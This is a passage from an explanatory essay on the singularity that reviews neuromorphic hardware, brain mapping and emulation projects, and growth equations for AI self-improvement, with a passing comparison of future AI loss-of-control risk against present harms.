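Suppose a research programme would reduce that 1 in 10,000 chance by a thousandth of its size, saving 800 lives in expectation. If the same money could instead prevent 1 percent of the deaths from a present danger that kills 100,000 people a year, it would save 1,000 lives in the first year alone. If the programme reduced the chance by a hundredth, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, more than the alternative would save in its first year. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.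 For a specific danger, such as losing control of AI systems that do research, people can at least debate the estimates and look for ways to reduce the risk. High stakes cannot make up for the lack of a definition of "the singularity", because nobody can put a meaningful probability on it without first saying what it is.

How much attention future dangers take from present ones also depends on how far work on the two overlaps. Riemer and Peter blame the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's poor security governance and call for guardrails. Someone who fears a future loss of control would want much the same improvements, so in this case the two concerns compete little for attention. They compete more directly for the time of officials such as those who heard Clark in Bangkok. TVN24 reports that officials there also discussed job losses, wider inequality between countries and the danger of a crash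 in technology shares. Talk of the singularity had not pushed those subjects off the agenda, though one meeting is not enough to tell how much more time they would otherwise have received.

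## What neuromorphic computers have achieved

In 2025 Zhejiang University unveiled a computer with more than two billion artificial neurons and described it as a stepping stone towards AGI, meaning an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Sixty years earlier, Good had guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. If brain-like circuits do lead to such a machine, people could track progress towards the singularity by counting artificial neurons.

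Engineers have built neuromorphic computers with neuron counts approaching that of a monkey's brain, and on some small tasks these machines use far less energy than ordinary chips. Neuron counts have risen quickly, but they are a poor guide to intelligence, and the machines' makers have not announced test results close to those of the leading AI systems. So far, these achievements are weak evidence for taking the singularity seriously.

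### How a spiking neuron works

An artificial spiking neuron collects charge from incoming pulses and loses some of it over time. Suppose a neuron receives pulses from two others, A and B. A pulse from A adds 6 units of charge and a pulse from B adds 4. These amounts are the strengths, or weights, of the two synapses. Half the charge leaks away between steps. When the charge reaches 10, the neuron fires a pulse of its own, resets to zero and does not respond to incoming pulses for one step.

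| Step | Pulses arriving | Charge left from the step before | Charge after the pulses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 6 | Silent |
| 2 | B | 3 | 7 | Silent |
| 3 | None | 3.5 | 3.5 | Silent |
| 4 | A and B | 1.75 | 11.75 | Fires and resets to 0 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 0 | Resting |
| 6 | A and B | 0 | 10 | Fires and resets to 0 |

Two pulses that arrive one step apart, in steps 1 and 2, leave the neuron at 7 without making it fire. When the same two pulses arrive together in step 6, the neuron fires, so the timing of the pulses carries information.

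Learning changes the weights. Suppose a rule adds 2 to the weight of any synapse whose pulse has just helped make the neuron fire. After step 4, a pulse from A would add 8 and a pulse from B would add 6. The sequence in steps 1 and 2, which failed before, would now bring the charge to 10. The rule uses only information available at the neuron and its synapses, so a chip can apply it while running.

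In step 3 no pulse arrives, and the circuit does almost nothing. An ordinary AI chip usually multiplies every input by its weight, even when the input is zero. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and ten of them carry a pulse, the ordinary chip does 1,000 multiplications, while the neuromorphic circuit does ten additions. The saving shrinks as more neurons fire. The rest period helps because it limits how often each neuron can fire, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*.

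Neuromorphic chips also save energy by moving less data, because they keep the weights next to the circuits that use them. Some designs calculate inside the memory itself. The current through a memory cell equals the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. If two cells store the weights 4 and 5 as conductances and receive voltages of 2 and 3, they pass currents of 8 and 15 into a shared wire. The total current, 23, is the weighted sum, calculated without moving the weights to a processor.

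### The machines and their neuron counts

*Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature* by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, reports that IBM's TrueNorth system reached 67 million neurons and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker reached 235 million. SpiNNaker's neurons are small programs running on more than a million ordinary processor cores. The machine has been running since 2018, according to heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*.

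Intel (2024) reached 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses with Hala Point, which it delivered to Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Hala Point has 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. Sandia's researchers planned to use it for scientific computing in fields such as device physics and computer architecture. Intel calls it a research prototype and says it is not intended for modelling real brains.

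Intel's main claim is that Hala Point can perform more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each watt on a conventional neural network. According to a footnote, the engineers had removed nine out of ten connections, only about a tenth of the neurons were active, and the input was random noise. Noise is a reasonable input for measuring how much energy the arithmetic takes, but it has no right answers, so the test did not show the machine doing anything useful.

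Hala Point, which contains more than a thousand Loihi 2 chips, can perform up to 20 quadrillion operations per second on such networks. This is about ten times the peak speed of a single B200, the Nvidia chip compared with the brain earlier, and the comparison favors Hala Point because the B200's figure is for more demanding 16-bit arithmetic. AI companies install B200s by the tens of thousands.

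SpiNNaker's successor went into operation in Dresden in April 2025, with 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips and over five million cores, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). Sources differ on its neuron count. A year earlier, TU Dresden (2024) listed 10 billion. According to eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*, 10 billion was the aim for a full-size machine, and Dresden was getting a half-size one with up to 5 billion. The abstract of a conference talk, *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025), also gives 5 billion.

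Steve Furber, who led the original SpiNNaker project, said that the Dresden machine had more than five times as many neurons as its predecessor. But its 5 billion neurons are 21 times the 235 million that Kudithipudi and colleagues report for the original. Furber was probably comparing how many neurons each machine could hold, at about a thousand per core, while the review gives the largest number that anyone had run. Because these neurons are programs, the count depends partly on how many an engineer assigns to each core.

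Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey computer, also called Wukong, contains 960 chips, each with more than 2.35 million neurons and 100 million synapses. It typically draws 2,000 watts. The university says the computer has nearly as many neurons as a macaque. Its researchers have used it to run a language model and to simulate the brains of a worm, a zebrafish, a mouse and a macaque at various scales. They also claim it is the first machine of its kind that can see, hear, use language, learn and reason at an advanced level, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), which relays a report from China's state news agency.

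The boldest claim came from researchers at Western Sydney University in Australia, who in December 2023 announced DeepSouth as the first supercomputer that could simulate networks on the scale of the human brain. The university's *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer* gives its speed as 228 trillion synaptic operations per second and describes this as rivalling the estimated rate in the brain. The researchers based the design on commercial chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, and hoped to have the machine working by April 2024.

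DeepSouth may not have reached that scale. SpiNNcloud (2025), which sells SpiNNaker2 systems, announced in November 2025 that a machine with 393 million neurons at the University of Texas at San Antonio was among the four largest neuromorphic platforms in the world. Dresden's machine, Darwin Monkey and Hala Point are all larger, so a working DeepSouth with billions of neurons would put the San Antonio machine fifth. However, the ranking comes from a seller and may leave out machines built from commercial chips, as Kudithipudi and colleagues' chart does.

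The newer projects of 2026 moved away from increasing the number of neurons. Researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built a chip that calculates inside its memory and can reconstruct the folded surface of a brain in under half a second. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) gives the highest figure for its speed. The Indian Express' *How Chinese researchers just mapped human brain 478 times faster* reports that the speedup over Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the B200, ranged from 50 to 478 times depending on the workload. This could help surgeons, who need an accurate map of a patient's brain during an operation, but mapping a brain's shape quickly does not bring the chip any closer to having a mind.

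EBRAINS, a European research network for neuroscience, describes plans to join at least 120 BrainScaleS-2 chips into a system with more than 61,000 neurons. The first BrainScaleS had 3.9 million by Kudithipudi and colleagues' count. The researchers are deliberately using far fewer because they want to study new ways of training and configuring such hardware, which doesn't require a very large system.

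### Why a share of the brain is not a share of its ability

The table compares the three largest machines with a human brain, using Carlsmith's round figures. The synapse shares are based on the low end of his range and would be a tenth as large at the high end.

| Machine | Neurons | Share of the brain's | Synapses | Share of the brain's | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 1.2% | 128 billion | 0.13% | Up to 2,600 W |
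| Darwin Monkey | Over 2 billion | 2% | Over 100 billion | 0.1% | 2,000 W |
| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | Up to 5 billion | 5% | Unclear | Unclear | Not given |
| Human brain | 100 billion | 100% | 100 trillion | 100% | 20 W |

By the same measure, TrueNorth had less than 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons and the first SpiNNaker had about 0.2 percent. The synapse count for SpiNNaker2 is unclear. TU Dresden's specifications for the planned machine list "10 billion neurons, 10 bill. synapses", which would be one synapse per neuron, too few to form much of a network. The "bill." may be a mistranslation of the German *Billionen*, which means trillions.

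The neuron shares overstate even the size of these machines relative to the brain. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, while the brain has at least 1,000. A biological neuron is also much more complicated than the one in the six-step example. When speed is included, the same machine can rate anywhere from a tiny fraction of a brain to more than one, depending on how it is counted. Hala Point can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a brain, and it processes 380 trillion synapses per second. That is more than the 228 trillion with which DeepSouth was supposed to rival the brain, although Hala Point has barely 1 percent of the brain's neurons. In its announcement, Western Sydney University also credited the brain with a billion billion operations per second, more than 4,000 times DeepSouth's figure.

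More importantly, none of these numbers measures what a machine can do. Intel compares Hala Point's neuron count to that of an owl's brain. An owl can find a mouse in the dark because evolution and experience have shaped how its neurons connect. Hala Point has room for a similar number of neurons, but somebody has to decide how to connect them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* confuses neuron count with ability when it likens a smaller system, with 175 million neurons, to "the brain power of a small mammal".

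In August 2026, the National University of Singapore and two companies unveiled a computer rack containing 16 million living human neurons grown from stem cells, according to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026). That is 0.016 percent of the number in a human brain, but the percentage does not measure how intelligent the rack is compared with a person.

Money may also be enough to build a system with as many synapses as the brain. Matching the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 1,000 copies of Darwin Monkey, which would together draw 2 megawatts, not counting the equipment to connect them. But nobody knows how to set the 100 trillion weights such a system would need.

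The machines have grown fast, though how fast depends on how the growth is counted. The largest SpiNNaker system went from 235 million neurons in 2018 to 5 billion in 2025, doubling about every 19 months, close to the 18 months that Moravec found for computing power per dollar in the 1980s. Furber's figure of a fivefold increase gives a doubling time of about three years. Zhejiang University's machines grew from just over 100 million neurons in 2020 to over 2 billion in 2025, doubling roughly every 14 months. If the Dresden machine's successors grew at either SpiNNaker rate, one would have 100 billion neurons between about 2032 and 2038. Kudithipudi and colleagues were more optimistic in the short run and expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026, but none of the machines described here has that many.

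### The case that these machines matter

In *Neuromorphic Chips*, Elton (2016), then a doctoral student in physics, argued that neuromorphic hardware offered a plausible path to human-level AI within a few decades. He noted that neural networks had succeeded largely because of faster hardware. The main ideas were decades old, but researchers could now run them on GPUs, chips originally designed for computer graphics. He thought the logical next step was chips that built neural networks directly into their circuits.

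Elton's argument relies mostly on energy use. The brain runs on 20 watts because it has very many slow parts working at once, while computers have far fewer parts working much faster. He says that a chip's power use typically grows with the cube of its operating frequency. By that rule, a processor running at half speed needs an eighth of the power, so two of them can do the original's work with a quarter of the power, provided that the work divides evenly between them. Neuromorphic chips can also do without a central clock, which can increase a chip's power use by up to 30 percent. Some designs keep working when a quarter of their components are defective, which should make them cheaper to manufacture.

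Elton cited the physicist Konstantin Likharev, who estimated that his own theoretical design could fit as many neurons and connections as the brain has on a piece of silicon 10 centimetres square. Elton concluded that neuromorphic hardware could match the brain in density and power use, and run thousands of times faster. He acknowledged a gap in the argument, because how the brain's thousands of interacting networks fit together, which he called its cognitive architecture, was largely unknown. He also acknowledged that human-level AI might use a completely different architecture.

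Ten years later, Elton's caveat has proved more accurate than his forecast. He expected neuromorphic hardware to be the main driver of better AI in areas such as character recognition and driverless cars, and thought Nvidia's next chips for deep learning would resemble neuromorphic chips more than GPUs. Hardware did matter a great deal, as he expected, but companies trained language models on huge numbers of conventional AI chips, without first working out the brain's architecture.

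Still, energy could matter to the intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues describe, which depends on running millions of AI researchers at once. If electricity limited their number, a chip that ran each one on a hundredth of the energy would let the same power supply support a hundred times as many. Intel claims energy savings of up to a hundredfold for its Loihi systems, but the published results it cites concern small tasks such as processing video and audio. A hundredfold increase would also be a one-time gain of between six and seven doublings, and further growth would have to come from something else.

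Learning during operation could be more important than saving energy. Riemer and Peter's objection about fixed parameters would not apply to a system that kept learning as it worked, and such a system's generation time might no longer include a long training run. Intel hopes language models will learn continuously on neuromorphic hardware, saving gigawatt-hours of energy on retraining, but presents this only as a possibility. Darwin Monkey's chips also support learning in real time, though learning to do research would require much more than a chip that can adjust its weights.

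In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rager and Webster discuss the hardware furthest from conventional chips in this section, networks of tiny wires that assemble themselves when someone puts a drop of liquid containing the wires on a surface. Each network is different, and engineers must train it after it forms. Making these networks could be much cheaper than making ordinary chips, which requires clean rooms and very precise equipment. It could also make powerful AI hardware harder for governments to monitor. But existing networks have mostly short-term memory, and Rager and Webster know of no training method that works only by changing a network's connections. They consider controlling those changes the main bottleneck.

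### What is still missing

Kudithipudi and colleagues have strong reasons to make neuromorphic computing sound promising, since they include Furber and people who work at Intel Labs and SpiNNcloud. This makes their long account of what the field lacks more convincing.

The first difficulty is software. A developer can train a conventional neural network with a free program such as PyTorch, which handles the difficult mathematics, and then run the result on many kinds of chip. Neuromorphic developers often have to work much closer to the hardware, and a program for one machine may not run on another. The few tools that are easy to use depend on a handful of researchers to maintain them. Programming with spikes also requires a different way of thinking, and the theory of how to combine neurons into useful programs is still incomplete.

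Researchers also lack a standard way to measure performance. They report energy, speed, accuracy and chip area, but have not agreed on which combination matters or which tasks to use. Any one of these numbers is of little use except for comparing very similar machines. Each laboratory can therefore easily announce a record, and the field would have trouble showing that it had overtaken conventional chips even if it had.

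The most serious gap is that nobody has identified an important problem on which neuromorphic computers have a proven advantage. Kudithipudi and colleagues compare their field with quantum computing, which has attracted billions of dollars in funding. Quantum researchers can point to Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring large numbers that would let a suitable quantum computer break widely used codes. Neuromorphic researchers have the example of the human brain, which shows that a very efficient thinking machine is possible. Investors have found the mathematical proof more persuasive, which is reasonable because the brain's example does not show that present neuromorphic chips copy the features that make it intelligent.

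Kudithipudi and colleagues question whether neurons and synapses are the right parts to copy. Some biological details may be irrelevant to a computer, and imitating them can make a program slower or less accurate. They concede that engineers could get many of the same savings without imitating the brain, although they think using evolution's solutions would be quicker. If designers of conventional chips adopt useful features such as skipping zeros or calculating inside memory, ordinary AI will get cheaper and neuromorphic machines will lose some of their advantage.

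Spiking neural networks might be as good as conventional ones and lack only suitable hardware. Ideas in computing sometimes succeed because the right hardware happens to exist, a pattern known as the "hardware lottery". Conventional neural networks had decades of limited success before GPUs made them practical. Kudithipudi and colleagues hope for a similar breakthrough, which they call an "AlexNet moment" after the image-recognition program that set off the boom in deep learning. However, the same argument could be made for any neglected idea, including bad ones.

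### Language models and a result that would count

Language models are the obvious place to look for a breakthrough, since they already do some AI research. Zhejiang University says that Darwin Monkey runs a "brain-inspired" large model from DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind one of the reasoning models in Evans and colleagues' article. The university says the system can reason logically, write text and solve mathematical problems, but its announcement gives no test scores, speed or energy use per answer. The computer's low power does not show that it is efficient, because energy use also depends on how long each answer takes. If a 2,000-watt machine took ten seconds to answer, it would use 20,000 joules, twice as much as a conventional 10,000-watt server that finished in one second. These times are invented, but without the real ones nobody can tell which machine is more efficient.

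SpiNNcloud says it is developing an architecture that runs language models with only part of the network active at a time. In its Hala Point announcement, Intel mentions language models only as something its technology could help with later. Even if these efforts succeed, running a finished model is a smaller achievement than training one, which usually depends on sending corrections backwards through the whole network.

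Alongside SpiNNaker2, which cost €9 million, TU Dresden ordered a €12 million cluster called Capella with almost 500 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The university listed drug discovery as one possible use of SpiNNaker2, but chose Capella to help train European language models. The leading AI companies have also built their systems on conventional AI chips, on a much larger scale.

A neuromorphic result could change this picture without using a record number of neurons. A laboratory could run a leading language model on both neuromorphic and conventional hardware, check that the answers were equally good, and publish the total energy each machine used. A tenfold saving would affect how many AI researchers a company could run, which bears directly on Chan and colleagues' argument. It would matter even more if a neuromorphic system did AI research for months, steadily improving from its own experience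 and keeping its earlier skills, without being retrained on a conventional cluster. Such a system might be quite small, because AlexNet ran on two GPUs.

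## What brain maps and brain simulations show

A neuromorphic computer with as many synapses as the brain would still need 100 trillion weights to be set. A living brain already has working values for all of them, and some researchers hope to copy those values. Whole brain emulation means simulating a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce what that brain does. An emulation of a good AI researcher's brain would already know how to do AI research.

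Emulated researchers could supply the labour that Chan and colleagues' argument depends on. A thousand copies of one scientist, each running ten times faster than a living brain, would do 10,000 years of research in a year, even if none were cleverer than the original. But one of the most detailed simulations so far runs 32 times slower than a brain, and at that speed a copy would do only about 11 days of thinking in a year.

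### Scan, interpret, simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap based on a workshop in Oxford the year before. It has three steps:

1. Scan. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them. Most workshop participants thought the images would have to show details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.
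2. Interpret. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses and estimates how each part behaves.
3. Simulate. A computer works out how every part changes from moment to moment, and exchanges signals with a simulated body and its surroundings.

This plan is attractive because nobody has to understand how the brain thinks. If the parts and the local rules are right, intelligence should emerge, as it does in a real brain. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake would therefore matter less, although researchers would still have to understand the parts.

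An emulation must also work for the same reasons as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

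The roadmap assumes scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the brain's finer workings do not affect the result. A programmer can emulate an old computer without tracking its electrons, but predicting turbulent water requires following the small eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. Most workshop participants expected to find one somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemicals inside each part of a cell.

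Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation is more testable than most early writing on the singularity because it lists its assumptions and grades success in steps, from an inventory of the brain's parts to a copy that keeps one person's memories and skills. They also call many aspects of the roadmap speculative. They thought emulation had a better-defined goal than AI, where nobody could measure how far away success was. AI has since advanced much faster, so a clear goal was not a good guide to which technology would arrive first.

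### Two maps and the distance to a human brain

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. Electron microscopes recorded the shapes of the cells and the positions of the synapses. Researchers then inferred which chemical each neuron releases, and from that whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

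In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is ten times as many synapses as the fly has, but slightly fewer neurons. Software detected the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The cube is about 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain, and its edges cut through fibres that continue outside it. Neither this map nor the fly's is a running model, so neither reproduces behaviour by itself.

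The table compares these maps with a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons according to Helmholtz's *How Brain Research Makes New Demands on Supercomputing* (2022). The last column multiplies each neuron count by $100. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs roughly this much per neuron, including imaging, tracing and checking.

| Brain or part of a brain | Neurons | How many times more a human brain has | Cost at $100 per neuron |
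|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 290 million | $30,000 |
| Mouse cortex, one cubic millimetre | 120,000 | 717,000 | $12 million |
| Fruit fly brain | 140,000 | 614,000 | $14 million |
| Whole mouse brain | 70 million | 1,200 | $7 billion |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 1 | $8.6 trillion |

The cost estimates for mammals are probably too low for present methods, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, so they take longer to check. Counting neurons also understates how much tissue there is to scan. A full scan of a human brain would cover about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, twice as many as the neuron count suggests.

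Images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2,000 to 2,800 exabytes), compared with about one exabyte for a mouse brain. The best compression methods shrink such data by a factor of up to 128. If they worked that well on a whole human brain, the images would still fill 16 to 22 exabytes.

### Why the worm is still hard

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work in which they traced neurons through printed images with coloured pens. An ordinary computer can simulate a network that small, so a shortage of computing power can't explain why nobody has reproduced the worm's full range of behaviour.

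A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not what effect each connection has. The artificial neuron described earlier fires when its charge reaches 10. If pulses from A and B add 6 and 4, together they make it fire. If B's synapse is inhibitory, so that its pulse subtracts 4, the charge is only 2 and the neuron doesn't fire, even though the wiring diagram is the same.

Electron microscopes show very little about the molecules that determine the answers to such questions. Researchers can roughly estimate a synapse's strength from its size, but the images don't show how excitable a neuron is or how its synapses change as the animal learns. The worm does learn, for instance by becoming more attracted to smells it associates with food.

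The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can carry messages between neurons that aren't connected by a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers switched on individual neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Activity often spread differently from what the connectome predicted, because of signals sent outside the synapses. This is probably the most troubling result for anyone who hopes to get a working brain from its wiring alone, because biologists know the worm's wiring better than any other animal's.

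Recordings of living worms could fill some of the gaps, but they are hard to make. The animal bends as it moves, and many of its neurons signal with small, gradual changes in voltage rather than the spikes most animals' neurons use. One of the larger studies followed about 150 neurons in the head for 16 minutes per worm, taking fewer than two images a second. Combining data from several worms also introduces errors, because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. White's original map also combined data from five animals.

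Because of these gaps, the OpenWorm simulation, a community project launched in 2011, had to use data from other species for many properties of the worm's cells. Its virtual worm can crawl, but signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to what it touches.

A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added the missing feedback and reproduced the zigzag path of a worm moving through a chemical gradient. It includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and its designers used an optimisation program to choose the synapse properties that best matched recorded activity. The match to that activity therefore results partly from this fitting, and the zigzag movement is a small part of what the worm does.

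### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the startup Eon Systems, shared a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a body and produced multiple behaviours for the first time. The claims in Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), are much more modest.

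Its starting point is a brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They built it from the fly connectome, using simple spiking neurons. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar or water, the model predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. The 95 percent accuracy that Futurism reports is for this 2024 model, which had no body. The model's predictions are good evidence that wiring alone can explain some simple reflexes.

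Eon linked that model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, virtual tastes and dust activate sensory neurons, and the program calculates the brain's response. A few neurons that carry commands to the body then set its speed and direction or trigger grooming and feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. The leg movements come from separate controllers, which engineers trained to imitate real flies. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The model includes vision, which Eon calls somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

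The simulated brain influences when the fly turns, stops or eats, while other software computes the movements. Randomly shuffling the brain's connections and leaving everything else unchanged could measure the brain's contribution, but Eon reports no such test. If the fly still found its food after the shuffle, that would suggest the connectome contributed little to the behavior.

The virtual fly also cannot learn, and it largely lacks hunger and hormones. It falls well short of the stage on the 2008 roadmap at which an emulation shows its species' full range of behaviour and learning. Eon warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

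### Simulations the size of a brain

Supercomputers can run much larger networks. In November 2025 Japanese and American researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the data came from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the team could not copy the wiring of an individual mouse.

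The simulation is detailed in another way, because it divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and calculates the voltage in each. Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that equally detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time. He also said the project's simulation lacked plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators and detailed input from the senses. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated cortex as being in a resting state, so there was no behaviour to compare with a real mouse's.

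Arkhipov thinks Fugaku could simulate a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons. But he told GeekWire that he was describing what the hardware can run, and that a realistic model would need far more experimental data.

Networks with simpler neurons have already reached the size of the human cortex. Researchers at Jülich in Germany once needed 28.5 minutes to compute one second of activity in a network of 520 million neurons. JARA's *Ready for Exascale* reports that better software cut this to 5.2 minutes, still about 300 times slower than real time. A Jülich team led by Markus Diesmann has since shown that a spiking network on the newer supercomputer JUPITER can grow to about 20 billion neurons, as many as the human cortex has. Futurism reports that the team now plans to combine models of smaller brain regions into a simulation of that size, with 100 trillion connections.

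Another project, Digital Brain, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, according to *CerebroSim* (2026). That paper presents a simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer. These projects test whether a computer can hold and run networks this large. They can't copy a person's brain, because nobody has a human connectome to load into them.

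Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main hardware limits at this scale are now memory and the speed of communication between chips. They estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes up to 4 million FLOP per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, 86 billion of them would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which fewer than 200 of the B200 chips discussed earlier could supply at peak speed. Storing the network would take 4,500 to 9,000 chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. AI companies already own far more chips than that, but the chips would also have to be connected fast enough. A human-sized simulation would be an engineering achievement, but it would not supply the missing biological data, which is the main obstacle.

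### Whether emulation could come first

The *State of Brain Emulation Report* has five authors, two of whom worked on the milestones described here. Arkhipov helped lead the Fugaku project, and Shiu built the fly brain model and is on Eon's team. Both have good reason to present the field as promising, but their report says that models of every animal lack enough data and that no simulation scores well on all ten features it rates.

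Zanichelli and colleagues expect the shortage of recordings from living brains to last in mammals. Microscopists can take as long as they need to image a dead brain, but recording every neuron in a living one runs into physical limits. The best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect complete maps and recordings from the same individual worms, fish and flies, and use them to learn how to predict what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. If that worked, a map might be enough to emulate a larger brain. Nobody has yet shown that it works, even in the worm, and fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

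Cost also suggests a long wait for a map of the human brain. The inflation-adjusted price of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work, halving roughly every five years. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a price of about 1.2 cents per neuron, which would take another 70 years to reach at the same pace.

Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and progress may already be faster, because the latest AI methods make at most a tenth as many of the most important tracing errors as earlier methods. Better AI could bring emulation forward by decades. But AI that capable might also speed up AI research, which needs no brain scans. Sandberg and Bostrom recognised in 2008 that AI might overtake emulation, and an emulated researcher now seems more likely to result from an intelligence explosion than to cause one.

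## What the mathematics of self-improvement requires

If a machine can design better machines, the improvements may accelerate into an intelligence explosion, continue at a steady pace, or fade, depending on how much each one speeds up the next. I. J. Good thought an explosion would be inevitable. Economists and AI researchers use a short equation to work out which of the three would happen.

### One equation, three outcomes

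Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given set of computers can do with it. The equation is

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly the speed depends on the efficiency already reached. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase, so it takes as long as the last one. For any other r, doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r, and each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes 12 months.

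| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 12, 17, 24, 34 | No limit |
| 1 | Equally long | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 41 months |
| 2 | Half as long | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 months |

When r is below 1, A never stops rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If r = 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, that time is 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months.

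The date on which the formula reaches infinity is very sensitive to r when r is only slightly above 1. At r = 1.01, it is 145 years away. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this sensitivity with a range of values of r that matches one published estimate. Among the values that lead to infinity, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 7 percent chance that it exceeds ten years. The average wait is infinite because r might be barely above 1.

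### Where the exponent comes from

The equation is only useful if researchers can say what r depends on. Several recent studies start from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology in an economy, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ measures crowding among researchers. Doubling their number doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ is 0.75, because some researchers duplicate one another's work or spend their time coordinating it.

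The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing exponentially. If β is 1, the same researchers add a fixed amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Jones took β to be above 0, which means a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth. He suggested that technology had grown exponentially anyway because it had allowed the population to grow exponentially too.

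With AI, better software supplies the extra researchers directly. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour equals computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Replacing L with C·A gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

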